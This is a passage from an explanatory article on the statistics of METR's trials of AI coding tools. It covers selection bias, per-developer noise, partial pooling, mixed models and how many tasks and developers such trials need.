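### Is the estimate a lower bound on the speedup?

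METR thinks its estimate probably understates how much AI speeds up the developers in the trial. The best reason to think so is the tasks that developers held back, and the unfinished no-AI tasks are probably another.

The argument holds only if developers have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about AI's average effect but better at ranking tasks by how much it would help. The second trial's data show a similar pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

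A gap of seven points wouldn't create much bias, however. If the missing tasks differed from the submitted ones by that much and made up 30% of the work, the estimate would be off by about two points. The bias would be large only if AI helped far more on the missing tasks than on those in the trial. That is plausible, because developers had the most reason to hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, but the trial can't show it.

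Epoch AI, a research group, found some evidence of extreme cases elsewhere. It asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, on a small but growing fraction of the days on which someone contributed, that person's output would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Work like this is unlikely to end up in a trial that forbids AI half the time. But people might not have done all of it without AI, so the estimates don't measure hours saved.

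Unrecorded supervision and lower quality could instead make the measured speedup too large. Both would have to be substantial to offset the effect of the missing tasks, and METR's interviews and surveys give more reason to worry about the missing tasks. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias. Its size is much less certain because it depends on how much work is missing and how AI affects that work, and METR measured neither.

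Sampling error separately limits the claim. Even if every bias hid some of the speedup, the true speedup for new developers could be smaller than the −4% estimate suggests, because the interval extends to +9%. The claim also covers only developers who took part. Those who refused may gain more from AI, but nobody has timed them. METR has since tried designs that give participants less choice, including a pilot in which everyone worked on the same research task.

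## Can a trial tell one developer's speedup from noise?

Selection makes it hard to measure AI's average effect on a group. Measuring its effect on one person is hard even when no tasks are missing, because each person completes few tasks and the time per task varies a lot.

Domenic Denicola, a participant in METR's first trial, has published details of all his tasks. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines of code that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends in early 2025, he spent 31 hours on 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

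Some of Denicola's estimates were far off. With AI allowed, a performance problem took four hours and seven minutes instead of the 30 minutes he had estimated, and writing a large batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. Without AI, a bug fix took six minutes instead of 20, and an infrastructure job took 90 minutes instead of 60. He wondered whether his results in the trial were bad luck.

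The result could easily have been noise. Suppose AI made no difference to his work and all his estimates were exactly right except the one for the performance problem. Comparing average log times, adjusted for the estimates, would then show his tasks taking 26% longer with AI. If the coin flip had assigned that one task to be done without AI, AI would appear to reduce his times by 17%.

### The standard error for one person

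If a developer does n tasks, half with AI and half without, the average log time in each half has a variance of σ² ÷ (n/2), or 2σ²/n. Here σ is the task noise, the standard deviation of log time that remains after accounting for forecasts and AI access. The developer's estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add:

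variance of one person's estimate = 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n

standard error = 2σ/√n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tasks.

The first trial's interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 on the log scale. The trial had 246 tasks, so σ is roughly 0.079 × √246 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.62. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, uses almost the same standard error, 0.080. With a σ of 0.62, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the regression predicts.

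This is an approximation, since it treats the noise as equal for all developers and in both conditions. The appendix to the trial's paper gives it some support. Becker and colleagues found that allowing the noise to differ between tasks hardly changed the standard errors, and that giving each developer a separate baseline explained little further variation once the forecasts were included. Most of the noise therefore seems to lie between different tasks by the same developer, which is the kind that matters here. If AI's effect differs between developers, some of that difference gets counted as noise, but correcting for even a fairly large spread (a τ of 0.3) would only lower σ to about 0.58.

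The true figure could also be higher. The same calculation for the second trial, which had about 800 tasks, gives a σ of around 0.8, if METR calculated that trial's intervals in a similar way. Denicola's performance problem took about eight times his estimate. If the regression had also predicted 30 minutes, a bell curve with a σ of 0.62 would produce an overrun that large only about once in 3,000 tasks. The regression may have predicted a longer time, but extreme overruns may also be more common than a bell curve allows.

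Developers in the first trial averaged about 15 tasks each. The standard error for one developer is therefore 2 × 0.62 ÷ √15 ≈ 0.32, and the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. A developer with an estimated effect of zero would have an interval from −47% to +87%. For Denicola, who completed 19 tasks, the factor is about 1.75, so his data alone could detect only a very large effect.

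METR's own calculation for another participant was no more precise. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* gives that participant's individual speedup as between −200% and 40%, which under METR's convention is a change in completion time of between −40% and +200% with AI. The interval is about as wide as the formula predicts for someone with nine tasks.

### The trap of picking winners

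Suppose that AI makes all 16 developers take exactly 19% longer, and that each completes 15 tasks. Their true effects are identical, but their estimates scatter around the average with a standard error of 0.32. The lowest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard errors below the mean. On the log scale, the best-looking developer's estimate would be:

0.174 − 1.77 × 0.32 ≈ −0.39

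This converts to −32%, so we would expect the results to include a developer who seems to save about a third of their time with AI, although AI slows that person down as much as everyone else. The developer with the worst result would seem to take slightly more than twice as long with AI. In the real trial, some developers completed far fewer than 15 tasks, so chance alone could produce even larger extremes.

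The Decoder (2025) reported that Quentin Anthony, one of four developers in the trial who were faster with AI, cut his completion time by 38%. Anthony thinks others slowed down because they treat the tools as a "magic bullet" and persist for too long when a solution feels close. He may well be right, and he may really be faster with AI. But if AI actually made all 16 developers take 19% longer, and each did 15 tasks, at least one would still look as fast as Anthony did in more than a quarter of such trials.

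The number of developers who appeared to speed up doesn't show whether AI affected developers differently, either. Becker and colleagues write that 75% of developers "experience slowdown", or 12 of the 16, but the other four may have appeared faster by chance. If AI truly slowed every developer by 19%, about 29% of individual estimates would still show a speedup, which is between four and five developers out of 16. The developers may still have differed a great deal.

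Medical researchers have made the same mistake. *Individual response to treatment* (2004), by the statistician Stephen Senn, discusses a trial in which the heart drug propranolol reduced the share of patients who died from 9.8% to 7.2%. At 10 of the 31 centres, however, the death rate was higher among patients who took the drug. Horwitz and colleagues took these centres as a clue to which patients the drug might harm. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the data and found no variation between centres beyond what chance would produce. The centres were so small that about 10 of the 31 should have shown a reversal by chance.

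### Separating true differences from chance

Even when no single estimate can be trusted, a trial can reveal whether developers differ, because chance produces a predictable amount of scatter. Any scatter beyond that comes from true differences. If the true effects are unrelated to the sampling errors:

observed variance of individual estimates = true variance (τ²) + sampling variance (4σ²/n)

With 15 tasks per developer and a σ of 0.62, the sampling variance of each developer's estimated effect is about 0.10. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.40, their variance would be 0.16, leaving about 0.06 for true differences between developers, or a τ of about 0.24. With an average effect of +19%, two thirds of developers would appear to have effects between −20% and +78% before correcting for sampling noise, and between −6% and +51% after.

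Sixteen developers are too few to estimate well how much the true effects vary. If all sixteen had the same true effect, the standard deviation of their estimates would be about 0.32 on average, but anything from about 0.21 to 0.43 would be unsurprising. The 0.40 in the example is compatible with no true differences. When the observed variance is smaller than the sampling variance, the subtraction gives a negative number, which analysts usually report as zero. A reported zero doesn't mean that the developers all have the same true effect.

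The calculation is possible because each developer does several tasks in each condition. Variation among one developer's times in the same condition can't come from differences between people, so it gives a separate estimate of the noise. METR's public data identify which developer did each task. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) uses these data in a statistics exercise where students consider whether the effect of AI should be allowed to vary by developer.

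A trial that times each person once, either with AI or without it, can't tell one developer's speedup from noise. Suppose that in a large group, half the developers take five hours without AI and ten with it, while the other half take ten hours without AI and five with it. If the trial assigns people at random, about half the times in each condition will be five hours and half will be ten. The results would look the same if AI had no effect on anyone.

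One indirect check is to compare how much outcomes vary in the two groups. If AI changed everyone's time by the same percentage, log times would vary equally in both, so a clear difference in variance shows that effects differ. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* applies this check to medical trials. It finds that in most of them treatment hardly changes the variability of outcomes, or even reduces it, and takes this as support for assuming a constant effect. That assumption is a reasonable default, but equal variances don't rule out large individual differences, as the example of five and ten hours shows.

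### "Responders" in medicine and exercise science

Many drug studies divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". Senn imagines a trial in which 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction try a new treatment once and it works for 700 of them. The treatment might always work for those 700 and never for the others, or it might work 70% of the time for every man. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations or anything in between, though only the first would justify looking for a genetic test to identify the men it helps.

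Measuring each patient once under each of two treatments doesn't solve the problem. Senn gives the example of two asthma drugs, where doctors consider an improvement of 200 ml in a breathing test worthwhile. If one drug is better by exactly 250 ml for every patient, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 100 ml, 36% of patients will still appear to improve by less than 200 ml. A researcher could easily label them non-responders, which is the same error as singling out four of METR's 16 developers as the ones AI helps.

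Suppose that 24 of 32 patients appear to respond the first time. Response could be a fixed trait of those 24, or every patient could have a 75% chance of responding each time. A second comparison for each patient would help distinguish the two. If response is a fixed trait, the same 24 should respond again and the other eight shouldn't. If it is pure chance, about 18 patients will respond twice, 12 once and two not at all.

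In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), Senn objects to treating response as a consistent and predictable property of each person. In one of Senn's examples, 71 patients tried a drug at two doses. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower one. It is hard to see what stable trait would make a lower dose work where a higher one fails, but chance would easily explain those eight results.

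Exercise science has had the same debate. Researchers measure people's fitness before and after a training programme and call those who don't improve non-responders, but fitness also varies from day to day, and the equipment adds its own errors. *Expanding the investigation of meaningful effects in physiology research* describes work by Atkinson and Batterham showing that this variation can sometimes account for all the apparent differences between people. They propose taking the variance of the changes in the training group and subtracting the variance in a group that didn't train. This estimates the true variance in response if the benefit of training is unrelated to the changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't identify who benefits.

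People may still respond differently. *Do Non-Responders to Exercise Exist* concludes that true differences exist but that it is unclear how much of the observed variation they explain. It is also unclear whether someone who fails to improve once would fail again. *Mastering variation* (2016), another of Senn's papers, goes further for medicine, concluding that the common belief that a treatment's effect depends strongly on the patient lacks sound statistical evidence.

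That scepticism may apply only partly to AI tools. A pill has the same ingredients whoever takes it, but developers choose when to use AI, what to ask and how carefully to check the answer, and their projects differ. The effect probably isn't exactly the same for all 16 developers, so it is more useful to ask how much it varies.

### Repeating the comparison within one person

The standard solution in medicine is a *replicated crossover trial*, in which each patient switches between treatments and receives each one more than once. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* uses a version of this design to compare blood pressure drugs. Each patient takes four common drugs, one at a time and in random order, then repeats two of them. Neither patients nor researchers know which drug a patient is taking. Without the repeats, a patient might seem to do best on one drug only because they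 took it in a season when their blood pressure was lower.

In an *n-of-1 trial*, one patient alternates between treatments many times. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that a set of these trials can show whether treatment effects differ between patients, and that a good prediction for one patient often combines their own results with everyone else's. The same method, called partial pooling, can be applied to developers, where it pulls noisy estimates of each person's speedup towards the group average.

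Replicated crossovers are rare. *Response heterogeneity* attributes this to their length and cost, and sometimes to ethical problems. The design also requires each treatment's effects to wear off before the next begins, which is doubtful for treatments like psychotherapy because patients keep what they have learned.

METR's first trial resembles a set of n-of-1 trials, since each developer switches repeatedly between AI and no AI. But a patient in the blood pressure trial has the same condition throughout, while a developer does a different task each time, which is why σ is so large. Developers also know when they are using AI. A developer could run a similar trial alone, but after 15 tasks the result would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

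### Why a person's own impression doesn't fill the gap

Developers can observe things that task times don't record. Denicola could see when an agent got stuck in a loop fixing formatting errors, or kept inventing a constant that didn't belong in the code. These observations help explain where the time went, but they don't show how long the task would have taken by hand.

Impressions of speed can also reflect other things, such as how engaging the work is. Denicola found that AI made some repetitive work more engaging, because getting the agent to do everything with minimal help became a game, but he didn't think it was faster. When he reread his notes, he saw how many false starts there had been and was no longer surprised that AI had slowed him down while feeling like a speedup.

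Long experience doesn't necessarily correct a developer's impression of their own speedup. Random errors shrink as the developer does more tasks, but a tendency to overlook time spent waiting or checking code affects every task in the same direction. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's help on average, which is a good reason to doubt an individual's estimate. But we can't correct that estimate by subtracting the average error, because people may misjudge by different amounts.

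A commenter told the participant whose interval ran from −40% to +200% that the study had shown their memory of being sped up to be "unambiguously wrong". The participant replied that they weren't sure their own data showed that. They were right to doubt it, because the interval includes both the 20% time saving that developers typically believed in and a tripling of the time. The trial gave them a reason to be less confident in their memory, and they said they were, but it couldn't establish whether AI had slowed them down.

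## Which statistical methods estimate effects that differ between people and tasks?

METR calculated the interval of −40% to +200% for that participant from the participant's own tasks alone. But 15 other developers did similar work with similar tools, so their results are also evidence about how AI affects this participant. An analyst has to decide how much weight to give the other developers' results.

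One option is to estimate each developer's effect separately, using only that developer's data. Another is to assume that AI changes everyone's time by the same percentage, which makes the group average the best estimate for each person. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives some weight to both the developer's own data and the group average. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) recommends it for studies that estimate many related effects at once, such as the effect of one childcare programme at eight sites.

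### How far to pull one person's estimate towards the average

Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the group's, on the log scale:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the person's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of true effects across developers. If developers barely differ, τ is small and so is w, because a result far from the average is then probably due to chance. If the person has done many tasks, s is small and w is close to 1.

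In the invented trial where AI made all 16 developers take exactly 19% longer, the best-looking developer appeared to save 32% of their time. An analyst with only the data wouldn't know that the true effects were identical. Suppose the analyst assumes a τ of 0.2, which puts about two thirds of developers between −3% and +45%. With 15 tasks per developer, s is 0.32, so:

w = 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.28

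pooled estimate = 0.28 × (−0.386) + 0.72 × 0.174 ≈ 0.02

This converts to +2%. The apparent saving of a third of the time shrinks to about no change.

| Method | Estimate for this developer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate | −32% | −64% to +27% |
| Partial pooling | +2% | −27% to +42% |
| One common effect | +19% | +2% to +39% |

The partial pooling interval is slightly too narrow because it treats τ and the group average as known. The last interval is METR's for the average. It describes this developer only if AI affects everyone equally, which is true in the example, so even +2% is too optimistic.

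If τ is 0.2, a developer's own estimate typically differs from their true effect by about 0.32 on the log scale, the group average by about 0.20, and the pooled estimate by about 0.17. Whenever τ is smaller than s, as it is here, the group average is typically closer to a developer's true effect than their own estimate is.

The weight also differs between developers in the same trial. In METR's first trial, it would be about 0.42 for the developer who completed 28 tasks and about 0.05 for the developer who completed two, even if that developer did one task in each condition.

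Gelman and colleagues illustrate the method with experiments at eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Coaching appeared to raise scores by 28 points at one school and lower them by 3 at another, but the standard errors were 15 and 16 points. Partial pooling changes the two estimates to gains of 11 and 6 points.

A developer could object that they aren't a random draw from the group. Quentin Anthony, who appeared to cut his time by 38% in METR's first trial, believes that he uses AI differently from the others. With a τ of 0.2 and 15 tasks, partial pooling would reduce his estimated saving to about 1%. If he is exceptional, that shrinks his estimate too much, especially since the formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, in which very unusual people are rare. His result alone can't show whether he is exceptional, but other information could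 help. If the trial included many developers who used AI as he did, the analyst could pool his estimate towards their average instead of everyone's.

### One model for all the developers

In practice, analysts don't usually estimate each developer's effect first and pool afterwards. They fit a *mixed model*, which does both at once. Reinhart suggests one for METR's first trial because its 246 tasks come from only 16 people. A version with the forecasts included is:

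log T_ij = α + a_j + (β + b_j)·AI_ij + δ·log F_ij + ε_ij

This is the earlier regression for METR's first trial, written for task i by developer j. α is still the baseline, β the average effect of AI, δ the adjustment for the forecast and ε the task noise. The two new terms are:

- a_j is the *random intercept*, the amount by which developer j's times run above or below the average for a given forecast. It is positive for someone who habitually forecasts too little time.
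- b_j is the *random slope*, the difference between AI's effect on developer j and its average effect. Developer j's individual effect is β + b_j, or e^(β + b_j) − 1 as a percentage change.

"Random" here means that the model treats the 16 values of b_j as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. It treats the a_j the same way, with a separate standard deviation. Most software also estimates the correlation between a_j and b_j, which would be negative if AI gave the most help to the people who overrun their forecasts most.

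The random intercept, a_j, matters when random assignment gives some people a larger share of AI tasks than others. If someone who always overruns gets mostly AI tasks, leaving out a_j would make their overruns look like an effect of AI. Becker and colleagues found that a separate baseline for each developer explained little once they had included the forecasts, so this was probably a small problem in METR's first trial.

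The random slope lets AI's effect differ between people. If τ is zero, every b_j is zero and the model gives one common effect. If τ is extremely large, the model does no pooling and gives roughly the separate estimates. For values in between, it pulls each developer's effect towards β, with approximately the weight given above.

Adding the slope also widens the interval for β if the aim is to learn about developers in general. Sixteen people are a small sample of experienced open-source developers, and a different sixteen would have had a different average effect. With a τ of 0.2, the standard error of β in the first trial rises from about 0.08 to 0.09. The interval becomes roughly −1% to +43%, so the slowdown is no longer statistically significant.

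### Why τ is so uncertain

The example used a τ of 0.2, but nobody knows the true value, and the result for the best-looking developer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed τ | Weight on own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +19% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | +13% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | +2% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | −15% |

A trial the size of METR's first one is too small to distinguish between these rows. If the true τ were 0.2 and each of 16 developers did 15 tasks, 95% of such trials would give an estimate of τ between zero and about 0.40, and about 23% would give an estimate of exactly zero.

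The second trial had 57 developers, but its task noise seems to have been larger. If σ was 0.8 and each developer did 14 tasks, the corresponding range is from zero to about 0.36, and the chance of an estimate of zero is about 17%. If σ was 0.62, that chance falls to about 7%. These calculations assume that every developer does the same number of tasks. In the trials the numbers were uneven, which makes τ harder to estimate.

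A variance estimate of zero is awkward because the software then gives every developer the same effect, with no warning that they may differ. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013) write in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* that such estimates are common when there are few groups. They propose a small penalty that keeps the estimate above zero. When the usual method gives zero, theirs gives a value about one standard error higher, which is still consistent with the data. A positive estimate makes sense for developers, who probably differ at least a little.

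A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing which values of τ the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. It then averages over all the plausible values of τ instead of picking one. In the SAT example, the most likely spread between schools is zero, but the Bayesian analysis also allows for a spread of up to about 10 points, so it doesn't give every school the same estimate.

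When there are few developers, the estimate of τ, the spread in true effects between developers, depends on the prior. Suppose the 16 individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.32, exactly what noise alone predicts. The usual estimate of τ is then zero. With a prior that treats all values of τ as equally plausible, the updated distribution has a median of about 0.13 and a 5% chance that τ is above roughly 0.34. With a prior that expects small differences (half a bell curve with a scale of 0.1), the median is about 0.06. That prior's median was 0.07 before the trial, so the analyst would have learned almost nothing about τ from 31 hours of work like Denicola's from each of 16 people.

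Some priors that look neutral can skew variance estimates. A popular inverse-gamma prior, with both parameters set to 0.01, strongly favours variances near zero, according to *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025). A uniform prior can instead produce implausibly large values when there are only about three groups. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, also shows serious problems with inverse-gamma priors. When there are few groups, he recommends a half-t distribution, which allows large values of τ but makes them less likely.

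An analyst may also choose a prior that favours small differences between groups. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes this as an option when wrongly concluding that groups differ a lot would be a serious mistake. A company deciding which developers get an AI licence might be in that position. The same prior would be a bad choice for someone worried about missing a few people whom AI speeds up enormously. With 16 or even 57 developers, it is best to report individual effects under several priors, so that readers can see how much the estimates depend on the data rather than the prior.

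### Testing whether developers differ at all

An analyst can test whether τ is zero instead of estimating it. A *likelihood-ratio test* compares how well the mixed model fits the data with and without random slopes, which let AI's effect vary. The result is significant if random slopes improve the fit by more than chance usually would.

The standard version of this test detects differences between developers too rarely, because τ can't be negative. When developers don't differ, the estimate of τ is zero at least half the time, so including τ often doesn't improve the model's fit. P-values from the usual statistical tables don't account for this and are about twice as large as they should be. An analyst can correct the p-values, ideally by simulating many trials in which AI has the same effect on every developer.

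A *permutation test* uses the coin flips instead of assuming a bell curve:

1. Subtract the average effect of AI from the log time of every AI task. If AI affects everyone equally, the results are the times those tasks would have taken without AI.
2. Shuffle the "AI" and "no AI" labels among each developer's tasks, estimate each developer's effect again, and record how much the estimates vary.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the estimates vary at least as much as they did before the shuffling.

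This better handles occasional extreme overruns, such as Denicola's four-hour performance problem. Its weakness is in the first step, because the average effect is an estimate. A careful analyst repeats the test for a range of plausible averages and reports the largest p-value, which makes a significant result harder to get.

Both tests have low power when there is little data. With a true τ of 0.2 and 16 developers doing 15 tasks each, a correctly calibrated test would give a significant result only about 26% of the time. For the second trial, it would do so about 30% of the time if σ was 0.8. A non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to drop the random slopes and assume that AI affects everyone equally.

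### Explaining the differences with measured traits

A random slope describes how much developers differ without explaining why. If researchers have measured something that might explain it, they can add an *interaction term*. Becker and colleagues used this regression to compare groups of tasks:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

X is 1 for tasks with some trait, such as being a type the developer knows well, and 0 for the others. β₁ is the effect of AI on tasks without the trait, and β₁ + β₃ is its effect on tasks with it, so the interaction, β₃, is the difference between the two effects. β₂ accounts for familiar tasks taking more or less time than others regardless of AI use. If β₃ is 0.2, the ratio of time with AI to time without it is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as high for familiar tasks as for unfamiliar ones.

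Assigning AI at random makes β₁ and β₁ + β₃ fair estimates of its effect within each group, but nobody randomized the trait. If AI slows developers down more on familiar tasks, the cause could be familiarity itself, or familiar tasks might tend to be in the oldest and messiest parts of the code. Adding more traits to the model helps only if the researchers measured the relevant ones.

Traits of tasks are easier to study than traits of people. Most developers do some familiar and some unfamiliar tasks, so each of them provides a comparison. But a trial of 16 people has only 16 values for years of experience, however many tasks they complete. Treating the 246 tasks as separate evidence about experience makes the interval too narrow. Keeping the random slope in the model largely avoids this mistake, because b_j then represents the differences that experience doesn't explain.

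With interaction terms, the analyst must choose which traits to examine. A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that searches through many traits and their combinations. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. A tree might first split the tasks by expected length, then split the short ones by project size. Each split is chosen to make the estimated effects of AI differ as much as possible between the resulting groups. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, the method normally uses half of each tree's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. It then combines the results from all the trees to estimate the effect for a given task.

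Causal forests need a lot of data. Even if a tree used all 246 tasks in METR's first trial, only 123 would be left for estimating effects. Three rounds of even splits would divide them into eight groups of about 15, and the effect in each group would have a standard error of about 0.32, the same as for one developer. Averaging over many trees smooths the predictions but doesn't add information. A company with tens of thousands of randomized tasks could use a causal forest to look for patterns nobody had thought of. For METR's trials, it is more sensible to estimate one or two interactions chosen in advance.

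### What a reanalysis of the second trial found

In March 2026, TFD applied several of these methods to the data METR released from its second trial. An ordinary regression gave an average change in time of −6%. A mixed model with a random intercept and slope for each developer gave an average of −7%, and −25% for the developer with the largest estimated saving.

That −25% is less prone than a raw estimate to the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many estimates, because the model has already pulled it towards the average. But how far the model pulls it depends on the estimate of τ, which TFD doesn't report. If σ was 0.8 and each developer did 14 tasks, a τ of 0.2 would produce a largest saving of roughly 25% among 57 developers. Even if all 57 had the same true effect, chance would give an estimate of τ at least that high about one time in ten, so the result is only weak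 evidence that the developers differ.

TFD describes the data without calculating intervals. On the same rough assumptions, the interval for the highest developer would run from about −47% to +7%. It would be narrower if that person did many more tasks than average.

TFD's estimated savings, 12% for tasks with a forecast saving of at least an hour and 5% for other tasks, came from a model with an interaction term. With about 800 tasks, the difference in savings between two equally sized groups would have a standard error of at least 0.11 on the log scale. The gap between 5% and 12% is about 0.08 on that scale, so chance could easily have produced it.

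The choice of cutoff adds to the doubt. TFD first tried the raw difference between the two forecasts, got odd results, and switched to a cutoff. Some experimentation then suggested that higher cutoffs gave larger gaps between the groups, and TFD aimed for a figure that leaned towards large speedups, to use in a later calculation. TFD discloses this, but the 12% is probably somewhat inflated as a result.

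A cutoff in minutes also mixes task length with expected speedup. A 50-minute task can't have a forecast saving of 60 minutes, even if the developer expects AI to do it instantly, while a ten-hour task qualifies if the developer expects AI to save a tenth of the time. The comparison may therefore be partly between long and short tasks. Since the model measures proportional changes, the proportion of time developers expected to save would be a better trait to use.

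The later calculation roughly adjusted for selection and produced a time saving of 20%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumed that the saving on missing tasks was seven points larger than the 7% average, because that was the gap between 5% and 12%. Averaging 7% and 14% gives about 10.5%. For the missing developers, TFD started from the highest individual estimate, 25%, and added the same seven points to get 32%. The average of those two is 28.5%. The midpoint of 10.5% and 28.5% is about 20%.

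Most of the increase comes from assuming that each missing developer gained as much as the person with the highest estimate. On its own, the assumption about tasks would raise the saving only from 7% to about 10.5%. There is also little reason to think that half the work is missing, because TFD relies on METR's survey, which doesn't show how many tasks each developer held back.

TFD says that its inputs deliberately lean towards large speedups, and that the 20% is neither a correction for selection nor a personal best guess. The 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the developer who avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it described a 90% time saving, far more than the adjustment allows for.

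### Guarding against false discoveries

An analyst who tests enough people or subgroups will probably find at least one significant result by chance. If AI had no effect on any of 16 developers, the chance that at least one would show a significant effect at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Becker and colleagues eventually considered 21 factors, for which the chance would be about 66% if the factors were independent and none had an effect.

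The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16 developers, each result would need a p-value below about 0.003. For a developer with 15 tasks, the effect would be significant only if they appeared to save at least 61% of their time or take at least 157% longer. The correction prevents most false discoveries but also hides most real effects. A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of significant results that are false. In the childcare example, the programme had a significant effect at seven of the eight sites without correction, at six with the false discovery rate controlled, and at five with Bonferroni.

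Gelman and colleagues think these corrections address the wrong problem. The corrections guard against finding an effect when the true effect is exactly zero, a case they consider rare in social research. They consider it more serious to get the direction of a difference wrong, for instance by concluding that AI helps Ana more than Ben when the opposite is true. They argue that partial pooling makes such mistakes less common because it moves the estimates closer together, so fewer comparisons look significant.

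They tested this by simulating the eight schools 1,000 times with true effects that varied only a little. With separate estimates, at least one pair of schools differed significantly in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With partial pooling, at least one pair differed significantly in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of the significant differences were in the right direction. When the true effects varied twice as much, 86% of the significant differences were in the right direction with separate estimates and 96% with partial pooling. If τ is 0.2, the ratio of true differences to noise in METR's first trial is between the ratios in these two cases.

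Partial pooling can correct only for comparisons in the model, so it doesn't help if an analyst tries several cutoffs and includes only one. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study which found that 52% of babies born to "very attractive" parents were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The survey measured attractiveness on a five-point scale in several waves, and they count 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the p-value would have to be below 0.0025. They also point out that a simple trend across the whole scale would have needed no cutoff.

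Becker and colleagues counted a task as familiar if the developer rated their experience with that type of task above 3 out of 5, a cutoff they chose because it divided the tasks roughly evenly. This is safer than choosing a cutoff for the result it gives, though readers have to trust that this was the researchers' reason.

With *pre-registration*, readers don't have to trust that researchers planned their analysis before seeing the results. Researchers publish in advance the traits they will examine, the cutoffs, the model, and how they will correct for multiple tests. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label those findings as exploratory. But a plan can miss what turns out to matter. A plan from early 2025 might not have included how many agents a developer runs at once, which had become important by the end of the year.

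Researchers can use a second dataset to test a pattern they found by exploring the first. In METR's first trial, AI didn't slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of about a third or more. TFD's comparison suggests the same pattern, which makes it more believable than if TFD had been the first to notice it. But TFD used a different cutoff, chosen after looking at the new data. A fairer test would apply the first trial's cutoff unchanged to the second trial's tasks. METR has published both datasets, so anyone could run this test, although with about 800 tasks it would detect only a large difference.

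## How many developers and tasks would a trial need?

METR's second trial had more than three times as many tasks as the first, yet the confidence interval for new developers still ran from −15% to +9%. How many tasks a trial needs depends on what it is meant to measure. A few hundred can be enough to detect a large average effect, but measuring how the effect differs between two groups can take thousands.

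### The average effect

Suppose J developers each do n tasks, half with AI and half without. On the log scale, the variance of the estimated average effect is:

variance = τ²/J + 4σ²/(Jn)

The first term exists because AI affects developers differently, so a different set of J people would have a different average effect. The second term comes from task noise. One person's estimate has a variance of 4σ²/n, and averaging over J people divides that variance by J.

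Recruiting more developers shrinks both terms, while adding tasks per developer shrinks only the second. With the σ of 0.62 implied by the first trial and an assumed τ of 0.2, the two terms are equal at about 38 tasks per developer. Beyond that, most of the error comes from which developers took part. Even if 16 developers did an unlimited number of tasks, the standard error would be 0.05.

A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 therefore gives the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect:

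| Developers × tasks each | Total tasks | Standard error | Smallest detectable saving | Smallest detectable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 15 (like the first trial) | 240 | 0.094 | −23% | +30% |
| 57 × 14 (like the second trial) | 798 | 0.051 | −13% | +15% |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 0.024 | −7% | +7% |
| 16 × 250 | 4,000 | 0.054 | −14% | +16% |

The last two designs have the same number of tasks, but the standard error with 200 developers is less than half that with 16. The 16-developer design is no more precise than a trial of 57 people with a fifth as many tasks.

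The second row is probably optimistic. If σ was really 0.8 in the second trial, as its intervals suggest, the smallest detectable saving was about 16%. The estimated saving for new developers was only 4%. Even with a σ of 0.62, reliably detecting a saving that small would take about 700 developers doing 14 tasks each. At two hours per task and $50 an hour, their pay would come to about $1 million.

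### The effect on one person

The standard error for one person, 2σ/√n, also determines how many tasks that person must do. For a 95% interval that extends 0.2 in either direction on the log scale, or about 20%:

n = (1.96 × 2 × 0.62 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 148

This is about 150 tasks, or 300 hours of work at two hours each. The table shows the cost at the two rates METR has paid:

| Interval extends by a factor of | Tasks | Hours | Pay at $50 an hour | Pay at $150 an hour |
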